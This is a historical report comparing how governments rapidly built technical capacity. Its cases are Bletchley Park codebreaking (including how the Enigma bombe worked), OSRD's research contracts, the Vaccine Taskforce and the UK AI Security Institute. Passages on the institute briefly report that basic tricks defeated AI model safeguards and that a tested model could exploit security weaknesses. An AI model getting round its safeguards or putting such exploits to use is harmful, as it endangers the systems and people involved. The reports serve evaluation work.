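# Historical precedents for rapidly creating state scientific and technical capacity

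## The bodies compared and what counts as competence

Since 1939 the British and American governments have several times had to acquire scientific or technical ability within months or a few years. During the Second World War they needed to break ciphers and develop radar and an atomic bomb. During the Cold War the United States needed to develop spaceflight, and in this century both countries have had to fix failing government websites and respond to a pandemic. Each time, political leaders set up a new body or rebuilt an old one, and in most cases gave it unusual freedom to hire people or spend money. Most recently, since 2023, several governments have founded institutes to study and test advanced AI models that private companies build.

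Political scientists treat such abilities as part of state capacity. Williams, in *Beyond State Capacity*, defines state capacity as the bureaucracy's ability to implement the government's policy choices. Savoia and Sen, in *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, similarly define it as the institutional capability to carry out policies that benefit households and firms. Lindvall and Teorell (2017) define it more narrowly, as a state's power to coerce, bribe or persuade people who would not otherwise comply. State technical capacity is a different part of state capacity, namely a government's ability to do technical work itself, buy it well, or judge the technical work of others.

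### Doing, buying and judging

The staff at Bletchley Park, the country estate that housed Britain's codebreakers during the Second World War, produced intelligence that no firm sold. They devised the methods, attacked enemy ciphers themselves and passed the decrypts to ministries and commanders.

The Vaccine Taskforce, a British unit set up in 2020, bought vaccines that companies and universities were still developing and made none itself. Its skill was in choosing among them and negotiating terms. About 190 candidates existed worldwide in April 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), and by December the government had contracts for five.

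An AI institute judges models that companies build. In November 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. They had tested it before its release. In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, the then technology secretary told reporters in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute needs access to models to test them, and companies grant that access under voluntary agreements. It has no regulatory power and receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It can therefore have considerable technical capacity but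 almost none of the power that Lindvall and Teorell have in mind.

The three abilities overlap in practice, because nobody can buy well without judging what is on offer. Kate Bingham, the venture capitalist who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, recalled in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the original team was a small group of civil servants with little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry or knowledge of recent advances in vaccine development. Such a team could have signed a contract, but it would have had trouble telling a good vaccine candidate from a bad one.

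### The bodies

The table gives the main cases, with the person or department to which each body answered when it began.

| Body | Country and dates | Task | Answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park (the Government Code and Cypher School) | Britain, 1939–1946 at Bletchley | Breaking enemy ciphers | Head of the Secret Intelligence Service, under the Foreign Office |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | United States, 1941–1947; its predecessor dates from 1940 | Weapons research and military medicine | The President |
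| Atomic Energy Commission | United States, 1947–1975 | Running the atomic weapons laboratories and developing nuclear energy | The President, with a joint committee of Congress overseeing it |
| NASA | United States, since 1958 | Civilian spaceflight and aeronautics | The President |
| Government Digital Service | Britain, since 2011 | Rebuilding government websites and online services | The Cabinet Office |
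| United States Digital Service | United States, since 2014; renamed in 2025 | Repairing and improving federal digital services | The Office of Management and Budget, in the White House |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Britain, 2020–2022 | Securing Covid-19 vaccines | The Prime Minister and the business department |
| AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Britain, since 2023 | Testing advanced AI models and researching their risks | The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary |

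The entry for the Vaccine Taskforce does not show that it had two reporting lines. The National Audit Office found that the chair reported directly to the Prime Minister and was not accountable to either of the departments involved. A senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's performance and reported to the business department's accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. In July 2026 ministers announced the AI institute's transfer to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

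The two British bodies at the bottom of the table are directly connected. The UK government's June 2023 announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for the unit that became the AI institute.

### The ordinary rules of hiring and buying

When a government tries to build technical capacity quickly, the first obstacle is its own rules, most familiarly those on pay. Civil services pay by grade, so a department cannot simply match a private offer. The Star reported that staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Lower pay makes hiring harder but does not always prevent it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for private bodies over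 a single government regulator, counts fixed pay scales and slow hiring as impediments, but concedes that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff.

Open recruitment takes time even when the salary is adequate. British law requires departments to select civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, with some exceptions, such as short-term appointments. A department normally advertises the post, sifts the applications and holds a panel interview. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how well-meant standardised panels and name-blind applications can make niche technical talent harder to spot. The AI institute has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight. The Vaccine Taskforce instead found people by asking industry advisers for introductions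 and offering consultants secondments, temporary postings for people who remain employed elsewhere. By December 2020 it had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, of whom 79.9 came from outside the civil service.

Security clearance can delay a recruit who has already accepted the job. Checking a person's past is difficult when they spent much of it abroad. According to GovInsider, Britain's lengthy and restrictive vetting can stop experts who haven't lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings. This may exclude them from codebreaking or weapons research altogether.

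Competitive tendering requires a department to publish what it wants, invite bids and score them against criteria it has announced in advance. This works when the buyer can describe the product and several sellers can supply it. In the spring of 2020 no Covid-19 vaccine existed, and any developer might turn out to have the only one that worked. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) explains that the Taskforce therefore negotiated each purchase separately. The National Audit Office noted that officials used no common numerical scoring, which made it harder to compare afterwards how they had selected each vaccine.

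Large purchases also need a business case, a document that sets out the need, the options, the cost and the expected benefit. The British business department's rules show how many people then have to agree:

- A director general could approve an investment of up to £20 million.
- Anything larger went to the department's Projects and Investments Committee, which advised the accounting officer, and to ministers.
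- Above £70 million, the department's delegated spending limit (the sum it may commit without asking the finance ministry), the Treasury had to approve as well.
- The Cabinet Office had to approve any commercial purchase above £10 million.
- The Treasury had to approve anything "novel or contentious", whatever its value.

This process typically took four weeks. For the Taskforce, the Treasury raised its limit to £150 million per investment, the Cabinet Office raised its limit to £50 million, and the department cut the time to between seven and nine days. Every proposal still needed a full business case and a full assessment by the accounting officer.

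Some obstacles are specific to the task. The Taskforce needed a licence to buy vaccines legally, and obtained one with the help of Public Health England, which normally handled vaccination programmes and already held one. American scientists in 1940 had the opposite problem, a lack of established procedure. The federal government then paid for little outside research except in agriculture (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Earlier attempts at large-scale support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed accountability. OSRD and its predecessor therefore had to devise a way of buying research before they could fund much work.

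Open competition guards against patronage, tendering against favouritism, business cases against waste and vetting against espionage. A programme that avoids one of these rules has to manage the corresponding risk in some other way or accept it.

### Four measures of speed

Williams distinguishes hypothetical capacity from actual performance, which matters when measuring how quickly a new body became competent. A body that employs many specialists has hypothetical capacity, but it is competent only if outsiders rely on what it produces and it can show, with its own staff and evidence, when a supplier, a sponsor or the subject of its tests is wrong. These conditions exclude expert groups that nobody consults and purchasing offices that get good results from good suppliers without understanding them.

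Time to a working team is the time a body takes to assemble enough specialists of its own to begin its task. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth joined the British AI unit as its first chair in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. Eleven months later the unit had more than 30 technical researchers, he wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

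The first usable result is the first output that someone outside the body relied on, such as a decrypt, a weapon, a website or a dose of vaccine. Announcements do not count, and excluding them can move the date by months. The Vaccine Taskforce struck its first deal, for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, on 17 May 2020, and the supply agreement followed on 28 August. Its first usable result came on 8 December, when the first patient received a dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

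Independent judgement is harder to date, because it is publicly visible only when a body contradicts somebody. In its first published tests, in May 2024, the AI institute found that even basic tricks could defeat the safeguards built into publicly available models. Its own researchers ran the tests, so this is reasonable evidence of judgement. The Vaccine Taskforce's scientists also examined candidates closely, but they relied largely on the companies' data, which some companies sent slowly, and a few companies did not respond.

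A body reaches full scale when it can handle its whole task, which usually shows in its staff or spending. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the financial year 1940–41 and $142.5 million in 1942–43.

These four dates can be far apart, and their order varies. A body that contracts work out can get results while its own staff is still small, because universities and companies already employ the people who do the work. Scale may belong to a different organisation. The Vaccine Taskforce needed about 200 people, whereas the health service estimated that giving the injections in England might take 46,000. The timing also depends on the kind of work. A buyer needs judgement before it signs a contract, so its judgement should come well before its first usable result. For a body that exists to judge, the two come at almost the same time. A body that does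 the work itself may produce results early with methods learned from others, and only later become able to develop its own when those methods fail. Bletchley Park, for example, began the war with knowledge of the German Enigma machine that Polish codebreakers had handed over in July 1939.

### When to start the clock

The Polish gift is part of an inherited base, meaning the staff, laboratories, methods and contacts that existed before a body's official founding date. Almost every body in the table had one, so the founding date is a poor starting point for measuring how quickly a body built its capacity. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, published with the Covid-19 inquiry's findings on vaccines, says that discovering, developing and approving a new vaccine can take between 10 and 20 years. No purchasing unit could have done all of that in the eight months between April and December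 2020. Before the Taskforce existed, the business department had planned to invest up to £328 million in vaccine manufacturing, including early work with Oxford and Imperial College London.

OSRD shows how much the choice of start date can matter. President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June 1940, with eight members and no other staff. The committee had started more than 200 research contracts by the time he created OSRD, which absorbed it, on 28 June 1941. Measuring from 1941 therefore makes it look as if OSRD had a national research programme on its first day.

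The recent cases have smaller ambiguities in their start dates. Bingham dates the Vaccine Taskforce to March 2020, while the National Audit Office and the government's own review date it to April. The British AI unit received its first £100 million in April 2023, gained a chair in June and was named the AI Safety Institute in November. Its first published test results, in May 2024, therefore came thirteen, eleven or six months after it began, depending on which event counts as the start.

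The most defensible starting point for a body is the day someone with authority gave it its task and the means to begin, with what it inherited described separately. Otherwise, NASA, which opened in October 1958, would get credit for aeronautical research its predecessor had been doing since 1915.

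## How Bletchley Park recruited and organised its codebreakers

The Government Code and Cypher School was nearly twenty years old when it moved to Bletchley Park in 1939. The British government had formed it on 1 November 1919 from the codebreaking sections that the Admiralty and the War Office ran during the First World War. Its public role was to protect the government's own communications, but it also secretly read those of other countries. *Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs* (Christopher Smith, 2018) reports that it began with 53 employees, half of them women in clerical and secretarial posts. Money was short between the wars, and even after a recruitment drive in the late 1930s the school entered the Second World War with about 200 staff. History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) puts the figure at 130.

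### Denniston's contacts and the Polish methods

The school's head, Commander Alastair Denniston, and several of his senior staff had broken codes for the Admiralty in the First World War. Other wartime colleagues had returned to university posts, where they could look out for suitable people. In 1932 Denniston asked an Oxford official to suggest candidates, and in 1935, during Britain's dispute with Italy over Abyssinia, he asked the same man for people who could translate Italian. Selected university officials drew up short lists of names for him. By 1938 the school was also running introductory courses for academics. Denniston's colleague Josh Cooper recalled in Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park* that Denniston dined at several Oxford and Cambridge colleges and got dons to promise to attend. Academics who took the course and joined the school then recruited others.

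Denniston was slower to act on Enigma, the cipher machine that most of the German armed forces used. The school had employed a few mathematicians since at least 1929, but it had almost no success against the military versions of the machine and had largely given up by 1939. Smith's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014) records that the school's first German naval subsection, set up in May 1938, consisted of one officer and one clerk, neither of them a codebreaker. British staff suspected that only an elaborate machine, which they had yet to design, could read Enigma quickly enough to be useful. Polish codebreakers had already built one, the *bomba*, and had used it with some success until the Germans improved their system. When the Poles shared their methods in July 1939, the British learned that a mechanical attack could work. When war broke out in September, Denniston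 therefore had a promising method and a list of people to call.

### Where the recruits came from

**Oxford and Cambridge contacts** supplied most of the early codebreakers. Denniston preferred young men with first-class degrees, and in 1937 the school turned down a 33-year-old applicant as too old. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician recruited through the same network, brought in several of his students, including Joan Clarke and John Herivel. The physicist Patrick Blackett, then a government adviser, played an important part in recruiting the mathematician Max Newman, according to Churchill College, Cambridge (2022). There is no reliable total for the number of people recruited this way, partly because one introduction often led to another.

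**Chess players** were few but prominent. Denniston began seeking out chess champions in 1938, according to *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi* in the London Review of Books. In February 1945 the magazine *CHESS* reported that a Bletchley team had beaten Oxford University 8 to 4, which suggests that the team had about a dozen players. One of them, the England international Hugh Alexander, had become head of the section that attacked German naval Enigma.

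**Linguists** translated the decrypts and worked out what they meant. Bill Bonsall, who had studied modern languages at Cambridge, arrived in January 1940 and rose to run the subsection that followed German fighter aircraft. The school valued linguists highly, offering £600 a year for three senior Italian translators when a junior codebreaker earned between £260 and £400. Their total number is also uncertain. The British Academy (2015) describes its list of humanities scholars who worked at Bletchley as a work in progress.

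**The Women's Royal Naval Service**, whose members were called Wrens, supplied far more people than any of these. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) reports 159 Wrens in March 1942 and 2,546 at the peak in the winter of 1944. Most of them operated machines. Interviews collected by BCS, the British computing society, suggest that recruiters looked at family background, schooling and skills such as languages. The women's branch of the air force supplied another 1,553 people by December 1944, many of them to run communications equipment.

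**The *Daily Telegraph* crossword test** of January 1942 is the best-known recruitment channel and the smallest for which a figure exists. After a Mr Gavin claimed that nobody could solve the paper's crossword within twelve minutes, the newspaper invited readers to try under supervision. Four people succeeded, according to The Gale Review's *Cracking the Enigma Code* (2016), and a few weeks later the War Office wrote to them about "a matter of national importance". If all four joined, they made up about one in 400 of the staff that March and fewer than one in 2,000 at the peak. They would also have arrived more than two years after Welchman and Alan Turing, the logician who designed the British machine for attacking Enigma.

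### How a guessed phrase became a menu

That machine, the bombe, ruled out Enigma settings. When an operator pressed a key on an Enigma, current ran through three rotating wheels, turned back at a reflector and returned through the wheels by another path to light a letter other than the one pressed. At least one wheel moved with every keystroke, so the same key could light a different letter each time. A plugboard also swapped letters in pairs before the current entered the wheels and after it left them. The recipient needed to know the setting, which consisted of the choice and position of the wheels and the plugboard pairs. With ten pairs, the plugboard alone allowed about 150 trillion arrangements.

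Codebreakers started from a crib, a phrase that they expected the message to contain. Here is an invented example, much shorter than a real one. Suppose they expect the word WETTER, German for "weather", somewhere in the intercepted text XETWEKRK. Because of the reflector, Enigma could never turn a letter into itself. WETTER therefore cannot begin at the first letter, since its first E would line up with an E. It cannot begin at the second either, because R would line up with R. Only the third place is possible:

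| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed text | W | E | T | T | E | R |
| Intercepted text | T | W | E | K | R | K |

Each column links two letters. Position 1 links W and T, position 2 links E and W, and so on. A diagram of these links, called a menu, showed the operators how to wire the bombe. The useful parts of a menu were its closed loops. In this one, W leads to T (position 1), T to E (position 3) and E back to W (position 2). A second loop runs from T through K, R and E.

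A loop allowed the codebreakers to test the wheels without knowing the whole plugboard. Take one possible wheel setting, and guess that the plugboard joins W to A:

1. At position 1, the wheels receive A. Suppose that at this setting they turn A into G. The plugboard must then join T to G.
2. At position 3, suppose the wheels turn G into M. The plugboard must then join E to M.
3. At position 2, suppose the wheels turn M into Q. The plugboard must then join W to Q.

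W cannot have two partners, so the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses about W fail (including the guess that the plugboard leaves W unchanged), the wheel setting is impossible.

The bombe made these deductions electrically. It had rows of drums that copied Enigma's wheels, and the operators connected them according to the menu. Current that entered at one guess spread to every other guess that followed from it. If the current reached all 26 guesses, the drums moved on to the next setting; otherwise, the machine stopped and someone tested the setting by hand.

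Many of these stops were false. Three wheels have 17,576 positions for each wheel order, and each position allows 26 guesses about what the plugboard turns W into. Each loop leaves, on average, one in 26 of the wrong combinations, so the two loops in the example would leave about 676 false stops for each wheel order, and four loops would leave about one. Plugboard swaps work both ways, so if W becomes T, then T becomes W. Welchman improved Turing's design by adding wiring that used this fact to eliminate more settings, which let the codebreakers use shorter cribs with fewer loops.

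Good cribs depended on clerical work. German operators often repeated the format and wording of earlier messages, but codebreakers could exploit this habit only if they could find those messages quickly. The school therefore kept a punched-card index, which took about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians to run.

### The companies and engineers behind the machines

The British Tabulating Machine Company, which made office punched-card equipment, ran this index under contract and also built the bombes. The school gave the bombe project a budget of £100,000, although nobody could be sure the machine would work. Two of the project's strongest supporters were not scientists. Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, was a career naval officer, and Frank Birch was a historian who had broken codes in the First World War. The first prototype arrived in May 1940, about seven months after development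 began, and an improved model followed in August.

Building the bombes took much longer than designing them. Each contained about ten miles of wire and a million soldered connections, and the company had other urgent government orders. Birch reported in August 1940 that Turing was certain he could keep Enigma broken with ten machines, but a year later there were only six. Each machine cost £7,500 and needed about ten people to run it around the clock. An order of twelve cost as much as a year's pay for 225 junior codebreakers at the top of their scale. Hut 6, which attacked army and air force Enigma, and Hut 8, which attacked naval Enigma, argued over who could use the machines, and the school did not set up a proper system for sharing them until 1942.

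The school produced its first usable results before it had a bombe. By April 1940 about 30 officers outside the intelligence services knew the true source of its material, and other users received decrypts disguised as reports from agents. By June 1941 its codebreakers had broken into U-boat communications, according to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*. In February 1942, however, the German navy added a fourth wheel to Enigma, which multiplied the number of settings by 26. A single run could now take 150 days of bombe time, so all twelve bombes then in use would have needed about two weeks to find one day's settings. The codebreakers did not break back into U-boat communications until December, using codebooks that British sailors had seized from a sinking U-boat and the old three-wheel bombes.

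Meanwhile, two engineering teams designing faster bombes quarrelled badly. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office research engineer in London, called the tabulating company's machine "thoroughly badly designed". Welchman blamed the Post Office team for damaging it during tests. The school's second-in-command, Nigel de Grey, let the tests continue on condition that the Post Office engineers did not touch the company's machines. American industry did more to solve the shortage. By the end of 1943, 75 of the 95 four-wheel bombes available to the Allies had been built for the US Navy.

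Flowers had more success with Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers. His team built it to help break a more complex German cipher machine made by the Lorenz company. The prototype contained more than 1,500 electronic valves, read 5,000 characters a second from punched tape and took eleven months to build. The Post Office eventually supplied ten machines. Neither the Post Office nor the tabulating company had been founded for intelligence work, and the school could not have hired and trained equivalent workforces in the time available.

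### The letter to Churchill and the growth that followed

By the autumn of 1941, ordinary staff were among Bletchley Park's scarcest resources. On 21 October four senior codebreakers, Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to the Prime Minister, bypassing Denniston. Their letter, published with later recollections as *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), asked for about twenty untrained women clerks, about twenty trained typists and enough Wrens to test the bombes' results. The lack of clerks had ended night shifts in the punched-card section and was delaying the discovery of naval settings by at least twelve hours every day. The four complained that their needs were so small that officials elsewhere found it hard to see their importance.

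Milner-Barry delivered the letter to one of Churchill's staff at Downing Street. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant to give the school all it wanted "on extreme priority". On 18 November the assistant reported that new workers were arriving very rapidly, though not all had arrived yet. Milner-Barry remembered seeing a difference almost immediately.

The figures that Smith gives across his two studies of the machines show how the school grew:

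| Year | Staff, in December unless stated | Wrens | Bombe runs during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 674 | not recorded | 273 |
| 1941 | 1,584 (March 1942) | 159 (March 1942) | 1,344 |
| 1942 | 3,116 | 613 | 4,655 |
| 1943 | 6,864 | 1,874 | 9,193 |
| 1944 | 8,955 (January 1945) | 2,546 (winter) | 15,303 |

Elsewhere Smith puts the whole organisation at more than 10,000 in December 1944. About three quarters of them were women.

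The letter cannot explain all of this growth. Churchill's order removed an obstacle, but demand was rising anyway. Complaints from inside the school and from the ministries it served led to a reorganisation in February 1942. Travis took over at Bletchley, and Denniston moved to a smaller diplomatic section in London. Travis replaced several section heads, including Turing, whom Smith describes as a poor manager. He also had many more machines to staff.

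The school could grow this quickly because the armed services and ministries lent it staff. By January 1945 the services supplied 5,599 of its people. Staff on loan usually stayed on their home ministry's payroll, which hid the cost. In 1941, for example, the Post Office listed its technicians' pay in an appendix to its accounts as "free services rendered". Smith traced nearly £12 million of wartime spending, which he considers a fraction of the total. Parliament had little chance of judging whether the money was well spent.

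### Eccentric genius or intelligence factory

Historians have spent two decades correcting the popular view that a few brilliant eccentrics won the codebreaking war. Jon Agar describes Bletchley by 1944 as an industrial enterprise, with a fine division of labour and machines at the bottlenecks. John Ferris, the official historian of Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, traces the mass processing of intelligence back to the First World War, when a British blockade department with 333 staff kept an index based on millions of intercepted messages. Christopher Grey, in *Decoding Organization*, dates the shift towards factory-like work at Bletchley to 1940–42, but does not think it reached every section. Codebreakers and translators kept much of the informality of a university common room, while machine operators worked under conditions closer to factory discipline. Nigel de Grey, a senior member of Bletchley's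 staff, wrote in 1943 that anyone who proposed such an organisation would be told to take a rest cure in an asylum.

Smith adds that the school rarely planned these changes. It bought machines and reformed its management when a crisis left it little choice. He also doubts that the arrival of mathematicians alone transformed the school, because it had employed some for about a decade without mechanising.

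The historians better explain how Bletchley produced intelligence daily and in bulk. In October 1941 the codebreakers already had the bombe and a method for using it, but a shortage of typists and clerks was delaying decrypts. But scale alone would not have been enough. More clerks could not have designed the bombe, and Turing began work on naval Enigma when almost everyone else at the school thought it unbreakable. Denniston's network was good at finding the few dozen people who could do such work, but it could not have found the thousands of others who made the work useful. The school got them from the armed forces, the civil service and its contractors.

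### The costs of recruiting by acquaintance

Denniston's network was quick and discreet, but it reached few people. In 1938 he was reluctant to tell the University of London about vacancies because the last three or four candidates it had sent were unsatisfactory. For one post he did not approach the women's colleges at Oxford and Cambridge because the school already had a good female candidate. Private school pupils won around three quarters of the scholarships at the two universities, so a search that began there excluded most of the country. Nobody can say how many able codebreakers the school missed, but its staff shortage in 1941 suggests it could have used them.

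Recruiters also treated acquaintance as a security check, assuming that a man with the right school, university and friends would keep a secret. John Cairncross had a Cambridge degree in modern languages and had worked at the Foreign Office and the Treasury, but he passed decrypts to the Soviet Union while he was a translator at Bletchley. His case shows that background was weak evidence of loyalty. It does not prove that open competition would have been safer, since he was one spy among thousands of staff and examinations do not test loyalty either.

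Bletchley's work stayed secret until 1974. In 1980 the intelligence officer Peter Calvocoressi attributed this to the shared values of the upper middle class, but those values cannot be the whole explanation, because thousands of clerks, typists and machine operators from outside Denniston's circle kept the secret too.

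## How the Office of Scientific Research and Development bought research by contract

For weapons research, the United States left most of its scientists on the payroll of a university or company and reimbursed their employers, whereas Bletchley Park brought its codebreakers into government. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former vice-president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the main designer of this arrangement. In 1940 he was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation, and chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the federal agency for research on flight.

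### Ten minutes with the President

The aeronautics committee gave Bush a model. It had its own laboratories, the heads of the Army and Navy air forces sat on it, and it could place a few contracts with universities. No comparable body existed for other weapons. According to *Scientists Against Time*, Baxter's official history of OSRD (1968), Bush had a colleague draft an Act of Congress to create one in May 1940. As German armies swept across France, Bush went to the President instead.

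On 12 June Bush showed Roosevelt a one-page proposal of four short paragraphs. Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes of discussion, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*. The order that created the committee on 27 June relied on the authority of a council left over from the First World War, so Congress did not have to pass a law. Bush asked for $10 million and got $6.5 million from the President's discretionary funds.

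Some people protested that a small group of scientists had made an end run around the established channels to get money and authority. Bush later wrote, "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." He believed the usual channels would have caused delay and might have deprived the committee of its independence.

Besides Bush, the members were:

- Karl Compton, president of MIT
- James Conant, president of Harvard
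- Frank Jewett, president of both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences
- Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech)
- Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents
- one officer each from the Army and the Navy

Bush put each of the five other civilians in charge of a class of problems. Compton's division covered detection and instruments, which included radar.

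To reassure the armed services, Bush promised in his proposal to supplement their research, not replace it, and he visited the heads of the Army and Navy within days. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expected urgent production problems to overwhelm his laboratories, and offered to hand over some of their research along with the money to pay for it. The Army had supplied three lists of projects by 20 June, a week before the committee formally existed. The Naval Research Laboratory, however, treated the committee as a competitor.

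At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee decided to contract out research rather than build its own laboratories. It turned mainly to universities, because American industry was about to receive enormous orders for weapons. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) calls this choice revolutionary, because no American government had asked universities to take on large war projects before. Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities to find out what they could do, and Conant asked fifty of the best equipped for details. By early August the committee had a directory of people and facilities, which its staff called "the Bible".

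### What the committee lacked

The new committee could pay for research to show that a weapon was feasible, but the military had to develop and manufacture it. The committee also had no programme in military medicine, although disease had killed more servicemen than wounds in nearly every earlier American war. It had the same rank as the military laboratories and the aeronautics committee, which made it hard to coordinate all three, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

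*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) dealt with these weaknesses by creating OSRD on 28 June 1941. It placed OSRD in the Executive Office of the President and made its director, Bush, answer to Roosevelt. Bush could now pay for development as well as research. He could also review the research programmes of the Army and Navy, though he could only advise them on the results. The order also set up a Committee on Medical Research, and an Advisory Council on which the civilian research bodies met the two services. Bush had hesitated to take on medicine because he thought doctors feuded more than other people. He agreed only when he was sure Roosevelt would support him in any dispute with other agencies.

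The original committee, its members still unpaid, continued under Conant but now only recommended contracts to Bush. Congress took over the funding, which allowed much larger budgets but made the programme depend on when Congress passed its annual spending laws. When these were late in July 1941, MIT's trustees guaranteed $500,000 for the salaries of the leading radar researchers, and Compton persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to guarantee another $500,000.

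### From a military need to a contract

A project could start with a request from the Army, the Navy or an Allied government, or with an idea from one of OSRD's own scientists. Specialists in the relevant section wrote a short proposal covering the plan, possible contractors, cost and time needed. The committee voted on proposals every week and sent them to Bush for a final decision, though he could approve an urgent request on the spot. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work usually began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

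A simple example of this system dates from October 1940, when the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in airmen's breathing equipment. The chemist Linus Pauling heard about the problem at a meeting in Washington and thought about it for several days. He designed an instrument that used the fact that magnetism affects oxygen much more strongly than it affects other common gases. The committee paid Caltech, where Pauling worked, to develop it.

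In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, which were graded by letter by more than thirty committees of medical researchers. The Committee on Medical Research usually, though not always, funded the proposals these committees recommended. Gross and Sampat report that nobody had tried such peer review in medicine on this scale before.

Once a device worked in the laboratory, someone had to make enough copies for a trial, which might need one radar set or several thousand rockets. In April 1942 OSRD set up an office to find manufacturers and speed up this step. OSRD also learned to send scientists into the field with the equipment, because military testers often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. The services assigned each project at least one liaison officer but kept moving these officers to other posts, a problem OSRD never fully solved.

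### Radar at MIT

Radar sends out radio waves and detects the ones that bounce back from an aircraft or ship. With very short waves, called microwaves, an antenna small enough to fit on an aircraft can produce a narrow beam. The basic science was well known by 1940, but microwave equipment was still too primitive for military use. Compton's division therefore included a section on microwaves, known as the Microwave Committee.

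The missing part was the cavity magnetron, a compact device that generated powerful microwaves. A British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought it to the United States in the autumn of 1940. The American committee chose MIT to turn it into working radar. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more, and it was close to the sea and Boston's airport, which the researchers needed for tests. They called the new centre the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose.

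The contract dates below come from the American National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | The British mission brings the magnetron |
| 10 November 1940 | About 20 scientists start work at MIT |
| January 1941 | They test radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings |
| 5 February 1941 | The committee and MIT conclude their contract |
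| February 1941 | The Army asks for experimental sets for its aircraft |
| December 1941 | The services have still not received any microwave sets |
| Early 1942 | Sets for finding surfaced submarines and intercepting aircraft at night start to become available |
| 1943 | Much of the laboratory's work shifts to engineering and production |
| 31 December 1945 | The laboratory closes, and the Army and Navy take over its completed projects |

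The laboratory had a radar set to test about two months after it opened, but it needed more than a year to supply the services. Its scientists had expected to give manufacturers a rough working model and leave the rest to them. But few companies had made radar before, and the parts came from hundreds of subcontractors, so manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device and prepare drawings. The engineers and the laboratory's scientists built and tested prototypes together before the companies set up production lines. In the later years, the laboratory's researchers also went into the factory with their designs.

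Military plans also shaped the research. From August 1942 Compton chaired a joint planning group on radar. The group imagined a future operation, such as a landing in North Africa, and worked out what radar the operation would need. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, took the group's conclusions back to his steering committee. Other staff went to the front or to military bases to explore how best to use the sets and to train their operators.

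The laboratory grew to almost 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion of radar, built to designs from MIT and elsewhere, which was about thirty times what OSRD paid MIT for radar research. OSRD could stay fairly small because the Army and Navy paid for most of the production.

### The terms of the contract

OSRD bought research effort rather than a finished product, because nobody could describe a radar set that did not yet exist. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date, but chose its own methods. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD could therefore end a failing project when its contract expired, without having to prove that the contractor had breached it.

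*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes OSRD's payments to universities as nominally "no gain, no loss." OSRD repaid direct costs, such as salaries and materials, and added an allowance for overhead, the project's share of building, heating and administrative costs. The allowance covered what universities would otherwise have lost on each contract, so even a small university could make a laboratory available to the government.

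Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the committee alone decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. They had often spent years and large sums of their own money on the same subject, and feared that the government might license their competitors but not them. After long negotiations, the committee offered a second clause, which gave the company the first right to patent an invention and the government a free, permanent licence to use it for defence. The committee had wanted the licence to cover every government purpose, but the companies would not agree.

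OSRD kept the original clause for medical contracts and for the big university laboratories, where OSRD had supplied much of the equipment and staff. It had used the new clause for the early atomic contracts, but the contractors agreed to return to the original clause when a bomb began to look possible.

The contract also let scientists start quickly without relocating. On 29 August 1940 the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, and work was under way on campuses across the country by the start of the September term. By October 1941 the research had involved 78 per cent of America's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists.

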